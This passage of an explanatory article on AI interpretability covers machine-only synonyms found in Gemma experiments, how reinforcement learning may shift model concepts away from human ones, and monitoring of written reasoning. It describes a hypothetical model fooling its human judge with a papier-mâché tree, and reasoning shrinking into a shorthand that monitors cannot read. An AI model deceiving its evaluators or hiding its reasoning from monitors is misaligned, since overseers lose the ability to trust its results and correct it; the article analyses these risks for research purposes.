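In one early experiment, the examples were all very short, single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Google's Gemma-3-4B for synonyms of the new word, one of its suggestions was "lack". Though this seemed like a mistake, asking the model for "a lack answer" about how to make tiramisu produced little more than a list of ingredients and an instruction to repeat. Asking for a single-sentence answer did not produce the same terse style. "Lack" also worked to some extent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model.

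Hewitt and his colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. These synonyms show why the third step doesn't test legibility. The word "lack" reliably changed what the model wrote, but a person told that the concept meant "lack" would not have predicted a short recipe. Longer explanations can be more useful. After training on incorrect answers, the model defined the new word as answers that showed no understanding of the prompt. Researchers could test whether such explanations help people by asking volunteers to read them and predict the model's next answers.

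The researchers also chose the concepts in these examples, so the experiments don't show that a model can explain a concept it formed itself. The researchers don't yet know when such explanations are accurate. If they can extend the method, it could help with concepts that the Jacobian lens may miss because they have no word of their own.

### When reward replaces imitation

Developers increasingly train language models by reinforcement learning after the models have learned from text. This training rewards results, such as a correct proof or a working program, so a model no longer has to reach them as a person would. Reinforcement learning can produce useful concepts that people lack, as it did in AlphaZero. But a language model starts with many human concepts, so reward may mostly strengthen and recombine those. How far its concepts move away from human ones probably depends on how much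 reinforcement learning it gets and on whether human concepts remain the easiest way to earn the reward.

The effect also depends on who or what judges the results. A reader of Gao's post suggested that a model rewarded by people for acting in a real environment, such as cutting down a tree when asked, would have to learn how their words correspond to the world. Gao replied that the person judging could still be fooled, perhaps by a model that cut down the tree and left a papier-mâché copy. Reward based on human approval therefore favors models that represent what people will believe. An automatic check, such as running a program, removes that pressure, but it also weakens the pressure to use concepts people would recognize.

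Some signs of drift may appear in what a model writes. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another model can monitor this text for misbehavior. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor.

Readable text is different from readable representations. Written reasoning is an output, so it can be clear without matching the computation behind it. Claude, for example, describes adding numbers by carrying the one, though its internal computation works differently. Conversely, a model's written reasoning could shrink to a private shorthand while researchers could still find concepts such as "fictional" or "deceive" in its activations.

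A decline in monitorability therefore weakens oversight, but it doesn't show that the model's internal representations have become harder to read. Both changes could still have the same cause, because a reward that favors shorthand in the written reasoning might also favor unfamiliar concepts inside the network. To find out, researchers could save copies of a model throughout reinforcement learning and ask people to predict each copy's actions, first from its written reasoning alone and then from descriptions of its active features.
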